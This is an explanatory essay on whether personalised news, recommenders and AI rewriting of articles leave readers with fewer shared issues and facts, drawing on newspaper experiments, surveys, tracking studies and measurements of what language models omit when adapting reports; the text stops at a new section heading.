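*Aftenposten*, Norway's largest national printed newspaper, already used software to arrange most of its mobile front page when it tested personalisation. Editors filled the first four positions and three or four further down, and decided which articles the software could choose from.

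*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the test. Three of its six authors worked for Schibsted, the newspaper's owner. Before the test, each article's score was based 50% on popularity, 25% on recency and 25% on how often readers had recently clicked it on the front page. The recency score included a news value that journalists assigned at publication. The personalised version reduced these weights to 40%, 20% and 20%, and based the remaining 20% on a prediction of the individual reader's interest. The prediction used collaborative filtering, which recommends articles that people with similar reading histories have opened.

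The newspaper randomly assigned about 58,000 subscribers to two equal groups for 34 days from 30 November 2023.

| Measure | Ordinary page | Personalised page |
|---|---:|---:|
| Articles opened, as a share of those displayed | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Displayed articles that at least one reader opened (daily average) | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Clicks that went to popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Gini index of clicks across sections | 0.552 | 0.542 |
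| Clicks per opened article (daily average) | 82 | 46 |
| Clicks per opened article (whole test) | 222 | 213 |

The share of displayed articles that people opened rose by 14.6%, mostly because they saw about 12% fewer articles. The number they opened rose by only about 1%. Holzleitner and colleagues consider this a benefit, since people found something to read sooner. But it is a drawback for shared information because each reader saw fewer headlines, and people who never open a story about the council may still learn from a headline that the swimming pool is closing.

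As a group, readers clicked on more of the available articles and relied less on popular ones. The spread of clicks across sections changed only slightly. The sections on display changed more, and a local editor would not like every change. News about Oslo, the paper's home city, fell from third to eighth among the most frequently displayed sections. The Gini index showed an improvement in diversity but did not reveal this drop.

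Clicks per article are the closest measure of how much readers' choices overlapped. On an average day, each article that anyone opened received an average of 82 clicks on the ordinary page and 46 on the personalised one. Total clicks hardly changed, so readers of the personalised page must have collectively opened about 1.8 times as many different articles a day. Over the whole test, however, the average article received almost as many clicks on the personalised page as on the ordinary one. This could be because people kept opening each article for more days on the personalised page.

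People may therefore have gone on reading many of the same articles, but on different days. This would do less harm to the knowledge they eventually shared than to the experience Benedict Anderson described, in which strangers read the same news within the same few hours. The timing could also matter for the council meeting about the pool, because a neighbour who reads the story on Friday can't join a protest on Thursday.

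The researchers left out clicks on articles that editors had placed by hand, including the four at the top of every reader's page. Readers were probably most likely to have these four in common, so overlap on the whole page must have been higher than the reported figures. No major event, such as the outbreak of a war, happened during the test. The results apply only to established subscribers using phones, and to a single setting of 20%. *Aftenposten* adopted the system afterwards.

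### Why the results on diversity differ

Taken at face value, the results show that personalisation narrowed what people read in Germany, reduced the variety of news on display in Denmark and spread clicks more widely in Norway. These results don't contradict one another, because the experiments differed in so many ways.

The German test compared personalisation software with an editor, while *Aftenposten* compared personalisation with a formula that gave half its weight to popularity. Such a formula tends to send everyone to the same articles, so almost any allowance for individual taste would have spread clicks more widely.

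The amount of personalisation differed too. In Germany, the software fully controlled one slot. At *Aftenposten*, it had a small influence over most of the page, and popular, recent articles could still rise to the top for everybody. Holzleitner and colleagues explain that a larger weight might hide major news from people who don't usually read about the subject. We can't infer from a test at a 20% weight what would happen at 60% or 80%, because the effect may not grow in proportion to the weight. For example, the pool story could stay on the football fan's page until the weight passes a certain level, and then disappear.

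The choice of algorithm matters because algorithms predict what someone will like in different ways. The German software identified the category a person was most likely to click on, so a keen football reader would tend to get more football. Claussen and colleagues found that readers' personal histories caused most of the narrowing, while data about other people's clicks had very little effect. Collaborative filtering can lead people away from their usual subjects. If many football readers also open cycling stories, it may recommend a cycling story to a football fan who has never looked for one.

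Collaborative filtering can even give people more in common. Claussen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online shop, where this kind of recommendation led individual customers to buy a wider variety of products but concentrated the shop's total sales on fewer products. Customers were often discovering the same new items. Publishers can also design for variety. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a ten-day test at a Dutch financial newspaper, in which a recommender that favoured newer articles produced more varied recommendations without becoming significantly less accurate.

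Finally, the researchers measured different things. The German result describes individual readers' clicks, and the Norwegian results describe those of a whole group. The clicks of *Aftenposten*'s individual readers may have become narrower too, as in the example of the nine stories. The Danish result describes what the website displayed, which people may not have read.

None of these directly measures what readers know in common. A publisher could get closer by picking random pairs of readers from each group and counting the articles that both had opened. *Aftenposten* recorded the clicks needed for this. But clicks are a poor guide to what people know. *Aftenposten*'s readers scrolled through only about half of the average article they opened, and people also learn the news from television, other websites and their neighbours. To find out what people know in common, researchers would have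 to question them about particular facts. They would also have to ask what people think others know to find out whether those facts are common knowledge.

### The gap between recommendations and reading

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined how closely people's reading follows a recommender's suggestions. The study used records from one mobile news app from January to June 2026, covering 1,583 users, about 95,000 recommended articles and 17,512 clicks.

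Park could check 11,440 of the clicks against the user's list of recommendations for that day, and only 11.29% were on articles from the list. Filling each list at random from all the articles the app recommended to anyone that day would have given 9.13%. The recommendations matched people's reading somewhat better than chance, but most reading took place elsewhere in the app. Headline sections accounted for 65.4% of clicks, and category pages for another 14%.

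The app's recommendations were also more varied than its users' reading. The largest category made up 37% of recommended articles and 69% of clicks. Some of this difference is due to sample size, because a person who opens five articles can't cover as many categories as a list of sixty, even if they choose at random. To correct for this, Park took a random sample of each user's recommendations, equal in number to the articles the user had clicked on.

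On one measure of variety, most of the difference between users' reading and their recommendations then disappeared among users with at least five clicks, and it was close to zero among those with at least ten. On the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the reading of the 251 users with the fullest records was still more concentrated than their recommendations, by 0.082, even after allowing for the small number of clicks.

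The records don't show whether users looked at their recommendations, or whether the app produced a day's list before or after a click. Park's study also had no comparison group, so it can't establish what the recommender caused. It does give reason to doubt that people read varied news just because their recommendations are varied. A publisher that added the pool story to every user's list would still have to check how many users opened it.

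People who read narrowly may still have plenty to talk about with each other. If 69% of all clicks go to one category, many of the app's users must be following the same broad subject. The app could then score badly on individual diversity even though its users shared a topic. Whether they also read the same articles would depend largely on whether the headline sections, where they did most of their reading, showed everyone the same stories.

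## Did the public lose a common set of issues?

Experiments inside newspapers can't show whether the people of a town or country still have issues in common, because a newspaper's website is only one of the places where they come across news. To find out, researchers have had to look at the whole range of what people read and watch.

### Pariser's prediction

The best-known argument that personalisation would leave people with little in common comes from the activist Eli Pariser. He coined the term "filter bubble" in 2010 for the unique selection of information that software builds around each person. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his book, Pariser says a bubble differs from a specialist cable channel or a partisan magazine in three ways. People who watch a golf channel share it with other viewers, but each person is alone in a bubble, which Pariser called "a centrifugal force,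 pulling us apart". People also can't see how the software filters their news, and they didn't choose the filter.

In a 2011 *New York Times* article, *When the Internet Thinks It Knows You*, Pariser wrote that two people who searched Google for "Egypt" might get significantly different results. He added that personalisation had begun to reach the websites of the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* the month before.

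He claims both that people will come across fewer of the same issues and that they will mostly see opinions they already hold. The second claim could be true without the first, because two people who read opposite opinions about immigration still share immigration as an issue.

Researchers can test the claim that the public lost a common set of issues. If it is right, two people who get most of their news from personalised sources should name fewer issues in common than two people who rely on newspapers and television. The audiences of different news outlets should also overlap less as personalised media spread.

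Because the filter is invisible, readers can't tell what the software has removed from their own page or from a neighbour's. This could also weaken common knowledge, even among people who happen to have read the same stories.

### The issues people named

In *Shrinking core*, Moeller, Trilling and colleagues (2016) surveyed a representative sample of 1,556 Dutch adults in October and November 2015. They asked each person to name the most important news event of the past week and grouped the answers into topics. For each day, they ranked the topics by how many people had named them over the latest three days. On average, 69% of people named the top topic, and 17% named one that ranked fifth or lower. Two people picked at random would therefore both have named the top topic about 48% of the time (0.69 × 0.69).

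To measure personalisation, the researchers asked people what share of their online news reached them through Facebook. The average answer was 19%. The researchers expected heavy Facebook users to name the biggest story more often than other people, because popular posts become even more popular, but also to name obscure stories more often. People who got more of their online news through Facebook were more likely to name an obscure topic, as expected, but less likely to name the top one. Newspaper readers and television viewers were more likely to name the top one.

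This fits Pariser's prediction, but the link with Facebook was no longer significant when Moeller and her co-authors controlled for age and education. Younger and better-educated people used Facebook more for news. They also paid more attention to less prominent topics, which they might have done without Facebook.

This doesn't rule out an effect of personalisation. The statistical models explained little of the variation in people's answers, and someone who gets a fifth of their online news through Facebook still gets most of it elsewhere. Moeller and colleagues also write that the common core of issues is shrinking, but a single survey can't show that without an earlier result to compare it with.

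A German study, Magin and colleagues' *Common Core in Danger* (2021), followed people for longer and compared whole lists of issues. Its 356 participants kept a diary for two weeks in 2016. Each day, they named the two political issues they considered most important and reported where they had learned about each. An earlier German-language article on the same diary, Geiß, Magin and colleagues' *„Common Meeting Ground” in Gefahr?*, uses the answers of 333 participants and explains the measurements in detail.

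The researchers calculated three things for each participant. The first was individual diversity, the number of different issues the person named out of a possible 28. Next came the share of the person's answers that had to do with the refugee crisis, the top issue of the time, including related subjects such as terrorism. The last was overlap, for which they compared each person's list with everyone else's:

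**Overlap = total number of issues shared with each of the other 332 participants ÷ 332**

For example, if one person named refugees, pensions and terrorism over the fortnight, and another named refugees, terrorism, schools and taxes, they shared two issues. The researchers counted each shared issue once per pair, however often the two people named it.

Relying on social media made no significant difference to any of the three measures. Relying on news media was associated with a larger overlap, but only among people with more extreme political views. The table gives the researchers' estimates for people in the middle and at either end of a seven-point left–right scale.

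| Participant | Different issues named | Answers about the refugee crisis | Average overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moderate, whatever their news use | almost 14 | about 55% | about 4.5 issues |
| Extreme, news media very important | about 14 | about 60% | just over 4.5 issues |
| Extreme, news media not important at all | 5 or 6 | about 40% | under 2 issues |

The last row is the least certain, because the estimates come from lines fitted to the whole sample and probably only a few participants were both at a political extreme and indifferent to news media. The difference between moderate and extreme participants in the share of answers about the refugee crisis was not statistically significant.

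The diary also can't prove that news media gave people more in common, because someone who already cares about many issues is likely to follow the news more closely. When Geiß and colleagues accounted for personal characteristics, such as how strongly people felt a duty to keep informed, the overall link between news use and overlap fell by half. Conversation was the only source linked with a smaller overlap, perhaps because people mostly talk about politics with those who think as they do.

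On this evidence, Pariser was wrong about social media as people used it in 2016, at least for major national issues. Social media didn't seem to pull people away from the common issues, but it didn't bring anyone back to them either. That leaves a more limited worry about people with extreme views who ignored the news media, because they had little else to lead them back.

The refugee crisis was also unusually hard to miss. People could much more easily miss a story like the closure of the swimming pool, and we can't tell from the diary whether they did miss such stories. The researchers left out answers that they could classify only as local politics, because any two people who gave such an answer were probably thinking of different events.

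### The outlets people visited

People often misremember where they got their news, so other researchers have used software to record their news use. *Exposure to news grows less fragmented with an increase in mobile access* (Yang, Majó-Vázquez and colleagues, 2020) combined records of Americans' news use on desktop computers and mobile devices. Earlier accounts of a fragmenting audience had often relied on desktop data alone. When mobile use was included, people were increasingly exposed to a diverse set of outlets that others also visited, and audiences with different political views used the same large mainstream outlets.

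This is the opposite of what we would expect if personalised media were dividing audiences. But people who visit the same outlet may not read the same articles. The bookkeeper and the football fan both count as visitors to the local newspaper's website, even if it shows one of them the pool story and the other the football story. The study therefore provides very little evidence about personalisation within a newspaper's own site.

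According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Mobile Phones Help Americans Encounter More Diverse News*, half of the Americans who were online read no news on any of their digital devices. Sandra González-Bailón, one of the researchers, said the divide between left and right may matter less than the one between informed and uninformed people.

*More platforms, less attention to news* (Yang and González-Bailón, 2025) examined that divide with records from about 55,000 Americans over 39 months between 2016 and 2019. A box on each television set logged programmes minute by minute, and software on desktop computers logged visits to websites and YouTube. People who followed the news on several of these platforms spent more time on it overall, rather than simply replacing television news with online news. As a result, a wider choice of platforms increased the gap between people who followed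 the news and people who had opted out.

Yang and González-Bailón had no data on printed newspapers, radio or local television news, so some of the people who seemed to have opted out of the news may have been reading a local paper. Even so, their results suggest that part of the public follows much of the same news while another part follows hardly any. This is a different problem from the one Pariser described, in which everyone ends up in a separate bubble.

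### Turning X's algorithm on and off

People choose their own sources, so neither surveys nor tracking records can show what a personalised feed causes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a randomised experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X offered its users two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the other, an algorithm reordered these posts, hid some and added posts from accounts they didn't follow.

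The researchers paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately test the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

Turning on the algorithmic feed changed people's opinions. Users who switched to it were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither turning the algorithmic feed on nor turning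 it off had a significant effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other.

Turning the algorithm off did not change opinions, probably because it had already influenced which accounts people followed. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists, whose posts they would still see on a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why earlier researchers, who replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 American election, found no effect on political attitudes. However, people who prefer a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that Gauthier and colleagues couldn't measure.

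The change in priorities is a form of agenda-setting, done by a company's software instead of newspaper editors. On average, X's algorithm moved people in the same direction, whereas Pariser described personalisation as sending each person in a separate one. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. If that pattern is real, the algorithm may have given people on one side more issues in common and widened the gap between the two sides' priorities. The researchers report average changes in opinion, which don't show how similar any two people's priorities became.

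The experiment also did not compare a personalised feed with one that everyone shared, because a chronological feed differs according to the accounts each person follows. The algorithmic feed may have contained more posts that other people had seen, since its posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 on the chronological feed. But news organisations supplied only 11.3% of posts on the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% on the chronological one, while entertainment accounts supplied 51.6%, compared with 42.4%, so X's users may have had more entertainment in common and less news.

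### People who stopped following the news

Americans seem to agree less than they once did about which issues matter. According to a review, Jill Edy and Patrick Meirick's *A Nation Fragmented* (2019) draws on public opinion from 1975 to 2014 to argue that there was less consensus about the country's most important problems than in the golden age of broadcast news. Newspapers' personalised pages came too late to explain most of this. Few people used the personal pages that web portals offered in the 1990s, and by Pariser's account personalisation was only starting to reach major newspapers' websites in 2011. By then, cable and satellite television had been giving people alternatives to the evening news for decades.

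A more recent cause is that many people have lost interest in news of any kind. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), based on surveys in 48 countries and territories, classifies 25% of people as casual or passive news users, up from 16% in 2021. These users typically follow the news once a week and have little or no interest in it.

When fewer people follow the news closely, two people are less likely to have seen the same stories. Suppose they can count on having seen the same main stories only if both follow the news more than casually. In 2021, 84% of people did, so the chance that two randomly chosen people both did was 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71%. In 2026, 75% did, and the chance fell to about 56%. This calculation exaggerates the loss for the biggest stories, which reach almost everyone, but is more realistic for moderately important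 stories that people hear about only if they follow the news.

### The move to social media and video

The Reuters Institute also found that social media and video platforms had become the most widely used source of news for the first time. In 2026, 54% of people used them for news, compared with 52% for television, 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps, and 10% for AI chatbots.

In 2021, the figures were 56% for social media and video platforms, 64% for television and 63% for news websites and apps (Press Gazette, 2026). The platforms' share fell slightly after 2021, but they took the lead because television and news websites each lost 12 percentage points. Much of the apparent switching between sources is therefore people giving up one source without taking up another.

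However, the share of people who get news only from social media and video platforms rose from 6% in 2020 to 12% in 2026. The Reuters Institute thinks many of them are in effect withdrawing from news and see it only occasionally, while doing other things online. If the German diary findings apply to this group, its moderates may still pick up the main national issues, while those with extreme political views are more likely to miss them.

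The platforms don't necessarily replace journalists' choice of issues, because people often use them to follow established news organisations. But the X experiment shows that an algorithm can greatly reduce how much of that journalism people see, even if they never unfollow a news account.

### When the local paper closes

The football fan may not see the pool story on a personalised page. If the local newspaper closes, the bookkeeper and the parent may miss the story too.

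Darr, Hitt and Dunaway (2018), in *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior*, studied the effects of 110 American newspaper closures between 2009 and 2012. They matched counties that had lost a newspaper with statistically similar counties that had not, and compared how people voted in 2012. For each county, they calculated the difference between Barack Obama's share of the presidential vote and the Democratic Senate candidate's share of the vote. A larger difference suggests that more people split their tickets, voting for different parties for different offices.

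Split-ticket voting was 1.9% lower in counties where a newspaper had closed. To check whether these counties had already been different, the researchers made the same comparison for counties that lost a newspaper in 2013 or 2014, after the election. They wrote in Scientific American that they found no difference in those counties. This makes it more likely that the closures themselves changed how people voted. The measure is rough, though, because an Obama voter who chooses a Republican senator cancels out a Republican voter who chooses a Democratic one.

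Darr and colleagues suggest that without a local newspaper, people rely more on national news or on the candidates' party labels. If they are right, people may share as many issues after a closure as before, but different ones. People in the pool's town could discuss the president with strangers anywhere in the country, but would have less to say to one another about the council's £400,000 figure. This is an inference, because the researchers measured votes and did not ask people which issues they considered important.

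### How much did newspapers' own personalisation contribute?

Newspapers' personalised pages were probably a minor cause of any loss of common national issues. Only about half of the people the Reuters Institute surveyed use news organisations' websites or apps, and many of those sites personalise little or nothing. Publishers that do personalise have usually kept the top stories the same for everyone, and those are the stories most likely to become national issues. By contrast, disengagement from news and newspaper closures can cut people off from the top stories as well as the minor ones.

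The internet contributed to many of the closures by disrupting how newspapers reached readers and sold advertising. It may well have harmed shared local information more by putting newspapers out of business than by helping the remaining ones personalise their pages.

This judgement rests on indirect evidence, because none of these researchers isolated the effect of newspapers' own personalisation. The Dutch survey used Facebook to represent all personalised news. In the German diary, newspaper websites counted as news media that give everyone the same content, although some may already have been personalising their pages. Both studies are about ten years old. Moeller and colleagues described news personalisation in 2015 as still in its infancy, and TikTok, which 20% of people now use for news, was not yet a major source.

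Small stories like the pool closure are a more serious gap in the evidence, because people asked to name the most important issue of the day or week will seldom mention them. Researchers would have to choose several local stories in advance and ask residents whether they had come across each one.

None of these studies measured common knowledge, either. Geiß and colleagues include it in their theory, describing a news outlet's audience as people who know about one another and know that they are receiving the same content. They write that two social media users will almost never see the same selection. But in the diary, they asked participants only about their own issues. Two people could have had four or five issues in common while each assumed that the other was thinking about something else. Someone who learned about the refugee crisis from the evening news might have been more confident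 that everyone else would name it too than someone who learned about it from a Facebook feed.

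## What changes when a model rewrites the same report for each reader?

A news recommender affects whether someone sees the pool story, but everyone who opens it reads the same words. In generative adaptation, a model rewrites the story for each reader, so two neighbours can open the same story in the same newspaper and learn different facts.

### From one report to many versions

The source report is usually an article that a journalist has written and an editor has approved. Suppose the newspaper follows up the bookkeeper's letter with a report containing four essential facts:

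1. The council plans to close the pool.
2. The council says the pool costs £400,000 a year.
3. That figure includes a one-off roof repair.
4. The council will discuss the closure on Thursday evening.

The publisher's software also needs a description of the reader. FT Strategies' *Customisation vs Personalisation* distinguishes customisation, in which readers choose what they want, from personalisation, in which an organisation uses their data to decide for them. Readers who press a button marked "simpler" know that a fuller version exists, but they may not know this if their version depends on their reading history.

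The software then gives the model the report, the description and an instruction, such as "Rewrite this article in 150 words for a parent of young children." The model writes a new text, which may share no sentences with the original and may change if the software runs the same instruction again. A journalist may then read the result, a second model may compare it with the source, or the publisher may send it out unchecked.

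The bookkeeper's version might keep facts 1, 2 and 3, because the bookkeeper reads a lot about council budgets. The parent's version might keep facts 1, 2 and 4, because a parent may want to go to the meeting. Every sentence in both versions is true. But the parent will arrive at Thursday's meeting believing the pool costs £400,000 in an ordinary year, and the bookkeeper, who could explain the mistake, won't know there is a meeting.

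### Liquid content

The news trade calls stories that software can reshape in this way "liquid content". Digiday's *WTF is liquid content?* quotes a January 2026 Reuters Institute definition of the term as stories that adapt in real time to a person's context, location or behaviour. FT Strategies' *Liquid content* compares a finished article to dried clay. Publishers could keep stories easy to reshape by storing quotes, events and dates separately and assembling them when a reader asks.

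Digital Content Next's *The renewed relevance of flexible content systems* (2025) traces the idea to Circa, a mobile app from the early 2010s that divided the news into such units. At that time, producing a version for every platform made more work for publishers. Now, according to WAN-IFRA's *Fluid news media* (2025), they can turn one well-researched article into hundreds of versions.

Most working examples are more modest than a separate rewrite for each reader. By mid-2025, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* was offering AI-written "quick versions" alongside its full articles, and anyone can read both. The Norwegian publisher VG has built a feed called VGX and uses AI agents to reformat material from across the company for it.

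The *Washington Post* went much further in December 2025 with "Your Personal Podcast", in which two artificial hosts discuss roughly four stories chosen based on a listener's history and interests. Chappell (2025) explains in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* that one language model turned each article into a short script and a second checked the script for accuracy. Listeners could change the topics and the hosts. A note in the app advised them to check what they heard against the original articles.

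*'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025) reports that the *Post* launched the podcast even though its testers had failed between 68% and 84% of the scripts in three rounds of tests. The testers had to fail any script they were unsure about, so these figures probably exaggerate how many contained serious errors. But staff also found invented quotations and scripts that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. Listeners who hadn't read the original article would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

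### What readers say they want and what they choose

Publishers are keener on these products than their audiences are. In the Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025), each way of adapting news with AI interested fewer than 30% of the people surveyed. Summaries and translations were the most popular, followed by customised homepages and alerts. Turning text into audio was among the least popular, though it topped the list of projects news executives were planning.

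Critics of personalised news often worry that readers will miss important stories. When a model rewrites each report for each reader, everyone can still receive every story, but some versions may leave out sentences. A missing sentence is much harder to notice than a missing story, which a reader may hear about from a neighbour or another newspaper.

The interest people express in a survey is also a poor guide to what they will do, so Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, built a news app and watched what Americans chose. The app used reports from the Associated Press. A model summarised each report in about 300 words, and other models rewrote the summary to be more entertaining, more positive, more negative or less complex. Some users could also choose a liberal or conservative version, while others could choose Facts Only, which removed opinion. Users changed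 the version with sliders, and the selection of stories stayed the same.

Offering customisation raised the share of people who downloaded the app from 6.8% to 9.6%. In a separate experiment, the researchers paid people to use it for ten days. Users who had the Facts Only option spent 46% of their time on it and 18% on the regular version. Among those with the political options, Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal version and Republicans spent 25% on the conservative one. The regular version was the most popular in this group, at 37%.

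People often read different versions of the same report, even when many of them prefer the same one. If time spent is a fair guide to which version people open, two users with the Facts Only option who opened the same report would have seen the same version about 30% of the time.

Customisation made people more satisfied with their news and had no measurable effect on their factual knowledge or on political polarisation. However, the researchers randomly assigned each person without customisation one of the eight versions, so that group did not share a common text either. The experiment therefore compared choosing a version with being given one, and it can't show what happens when a public moves from one common text to many.

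### What 480 versions kept

Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, measured what models leave out when they adapt the news. They took 12 published articles, four each from Germany, Australia and China, and had four models rewrite each one in its original language for five audiences:

- people aged 16 to 24 who get their news mainly from social media
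- radio listeners aged 65 and over
- people reading in a second language at an intermediate level
- residents of a small town or rural area
- specialists in the subject

The researchers gave each model two instructions. The basic one asked only for an adaptation of a certain length. The other told the model to change only the form and to preserve the facts, who said what, how certain each statement was and the balance between positions. With 12 articles, five audiences, four models and two instructions, this produced 480 versions. Those in English and German were supposed to be 120 to 180 words long.

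A researcher then picked out the information a reader would need to understand each article and agreed the choices with a journalist. The 31 items, two to four per article, were central claims, qualifications, important numbers or opposing views. Software checked whether each version still contained each item.

A model that rated the omissions found none that changed the main idea, and people who checked 40 of the versions agreed every time. The versions preserved essential information less reliably.

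| Model | Essential information kept, basic instruction | Kept when told to preserve meaning | Average distance between versions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.2% | 82.1% | 0.240 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 77.8% | 82.8% | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.6% | 79.9% | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 0.292 |

Across both instructions, the models kept between 70.8% and 80.3% of the essential information. Telling them to preserve the meaning added only 2.8 to 8.9 percentage points, and even the best result left out about one in six essential items.

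The last column shows how far the versions for different audiences differed from one another. Yu and colleagues used the Jaccard distance, which compares two sets of facts:

**Jaccard distance = 1 − (facts in both versions ÷ facts in at least one version)**

A distance of 0 means both versions kept the same essential facts, and 1 means they had none in common. In the pool example, the bookkeeper's version kept facts 1, 2 and 3, and the parent's kept facts 1, 2 and 4. Each kept 75% of the original's essential facts. They share two of the four facts that appear in at least one version, so the distance is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. An editor who checked each version only against the original would give both the same score and wouldn't see that each reader is missing a fact the other has.

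The average distances of 0.21 to 0.29 are smaller than that, and smaller than we would expect if the models had left out facts at random. Suppose every version independently keeps each fact with a probability of 75%. Two versions will both keep a given fact about 56% of the time, and at least one will keep it about 94% of the time. The ratio is 0.6, so the average distance would be 0.4. The models must often have dropped the same facts for every audience. When that happens, readers still share the same information, but they all get less than the original article gave.

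One German article reported on a plan to convert vacant buildings into affordable housing. DeepSeek's version for young readers explained the plan's aims but did not mention that safety requirements would remain in force, while its version for second-language readers did. If two neighbours read different versions and discussed the plan, one might object that the conversions could be dangerous, and the other, assuming they had read the same article, would wonder why.

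It is less clear that the choice of audience caused such differences. Each model wrote only one version for each combination of article, audience and instruction, and two versions for the same audience might have differed as well. The pair of audiences whose versions were least similar also changed from model to model, as we would expect if chance played a large part. For Qwen, it was young people and rural residents, while for GPT-6 Luna it was older listeners and second-language readers. Researchers could test this by generating several versions for each audience and checking whether they resemble one another more than they resemble the versions for other audiences. The effect on the two neighbours is the same whether the model dropped a fact because of their age or by chance.

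The word limit must also have caused some of the omissions, and Yu and colleagues didn't ask journalists to cut the same articles to the same length for comparison. But two to four essential facts usually fit in 150 words, so the limit doesn't explain all the omissions. The software that judged the versions also made mistakes. It agreed with people on 91.3% of the 103 judgements they checked.

Chopra and colleagues reported much better results, finding that 59,092 rewritten versions from their app kept 96.5% of the core facts. However, they compared each rewrite with the 300-word AI summary of the original report, so anything already lost in the summary did not count. They also defined core facts mainly as who did what and why it mattered, which is closer to what Yu and colleagues call the main idea. The figure was 82.4% when software simply matched facts with similar wording, and rose to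 96.5% after a language model rechecked the apparent omissions.

Together, the two studies suggest that models reliably keep the event but are more likely to drop the qualifications. In the pool story, every reader would learn about the closure and the £400,000, but some would not learn about the roof.

### Where form becomes meaning

Yu and colleagues also interviewed 16 media professionals, ten in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia. Many were willing to let AI change a story's form (its language, length, format and tone), but they wanted journalists to keep control of its meaning, which includes its factual claims, interpretation and the position it takes. The interviewees disagreed more about who should decide which stories go to which people.

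Journalists have always adapted stories to their audiences. One interviewee said that in a report on how music helps people recover from surgery, she used Taylor Swift as the example for younger listeners and Metallica for older ones. Changing the example did not change the medical finding.

Other changes that look just as harmless affect what a reader will conclude. A German radio producer compared two ways of reporting that people had reopened their shops. "They opened their shops again" is neutral, but "they could open their shops again" makes a listener suspect that something had prevented them. In Chopra and colleagues' app, the headline on the conservative version of one report was about Republicans balancing support for President Trump's reforms with local concerns, while the liberal version's was about bipartisan criticism of the reforms for overreach. People who saw only their own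 version's headline would have very different ideas of how much opposition the reforms faced. A publisher that offers such versions is close to writing to persuade, even if it only wants to please its readers.

Models can significantly change a text's meaning even when told to correct only its grammar. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* when they asked models to revise essays that people had written in 2021. The study used essays rather than news reports, but its result is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that telling models to preserve meaning helped only a little.

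A careful editor could catch many of these changes by reading each version. One interviewee already checks ten short versions of a master article for accuracy. But another pointed out that nobody can read every word of a thousand versions for a thousand users. Reading a thousand versions of one story at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours. A third interviewee said her organisation could not hire 15,000 people to check what the AI writes.

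Checking for accuracy would also miss the problem in the pool story, because neither the bookkeeper's version nor the parent's contains a false statement. An editor would have to list the facts that every version must include. Software could then check each version against the list, as Yu and colleagues' software did, although it would make some mistakes. The list would take a few minutes to write, and each story would need only one, however many readers it had.

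The interviewees had little direct experience of news rewritten for individuals, so their worries about audiences are mostly predictions. One of them, at a German public broadcaster, feared losing the "campfire" where people discuss information they have all received.

### Readers who cannot use the original

A single report is shared only by the people who can read it. Someone who has just moved to the town and reads little English would be far better off with a simplified or translated version, even one that leaves out the roof repair, than with an article they can't follow. They would learn that the pool may close and could ask a neighbour about the rest.

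Many people may be unable to understand the ordinary edition of a news report. IJNet's *Easy-to-understand news overview improves accessibility in Austria* quotes Fröhlich, an interviewee, as saying that 54% of adults worldwide can't understand quality news, citing a 2016 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The survey covered only participating countries, so it can't support a worldwide figure, and deciding how well someone must read to understand a newspaper is partly a matter of judgement. But even a much smaller share would be a large group of people. Fröhlich adds that many people who can't understand quality news turn to sites that publish false or manipulative stories, partly because those sites use plain language.

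In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, adapting articles to different reading levels was the most popular AI personalisation option in India and among the top three in Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. People who avoid the news were generally less interested in AI personalisation than others. But those who avoid it because they find it hard to understand were more interested than other avoiders, especially in simpler language.

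A model can also simplify a report's language without leaving out essential facts. In the German housing example, only the version for second-language readers kept the safety requirements.

Whether adaptation increases or reduces shared information therefore depends largely on who receives the adapted version. Suppose 20 of every 100 households in the town can't read the original report. If the newspaper offers those 20 a plain version, the number of households that know about the closure can rise from 80 to 100 without anyone losing information. If it also rewrites the report for each of the other 80, some of them will lose facts they would otherwise have had in common.

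Instead of a thousand versions, a newspaper could provide most of this access with one text in plain language and one translation for each of the town's main languages. It could afford to have someone read these few texts before publication. Everyone who chose the plain version would read the same words and could quote them to one another.

Some readers already make their own versions. Among the 10% of people who use chatbots for news, 34% use them to summarise it and 30% to make it easier to understand, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), so about 3% of everyone surveyed were getting simpler news this way. Nic Newman, a researcher at the institute, told publishers in July 2026 that AI would remix their content whether they liked it or not (Tobitt, 2026, *Claude's ability to remix 'liquid content' is 'serious challenge for news media'*). A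 newspaper can keep a copy of every version it sends out and correct the ones with mistakes, but it has no copy of a version that a reader made in a chatbot and no way to send that reader a correction.

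## Do AI answers leave readers with more or less in common?

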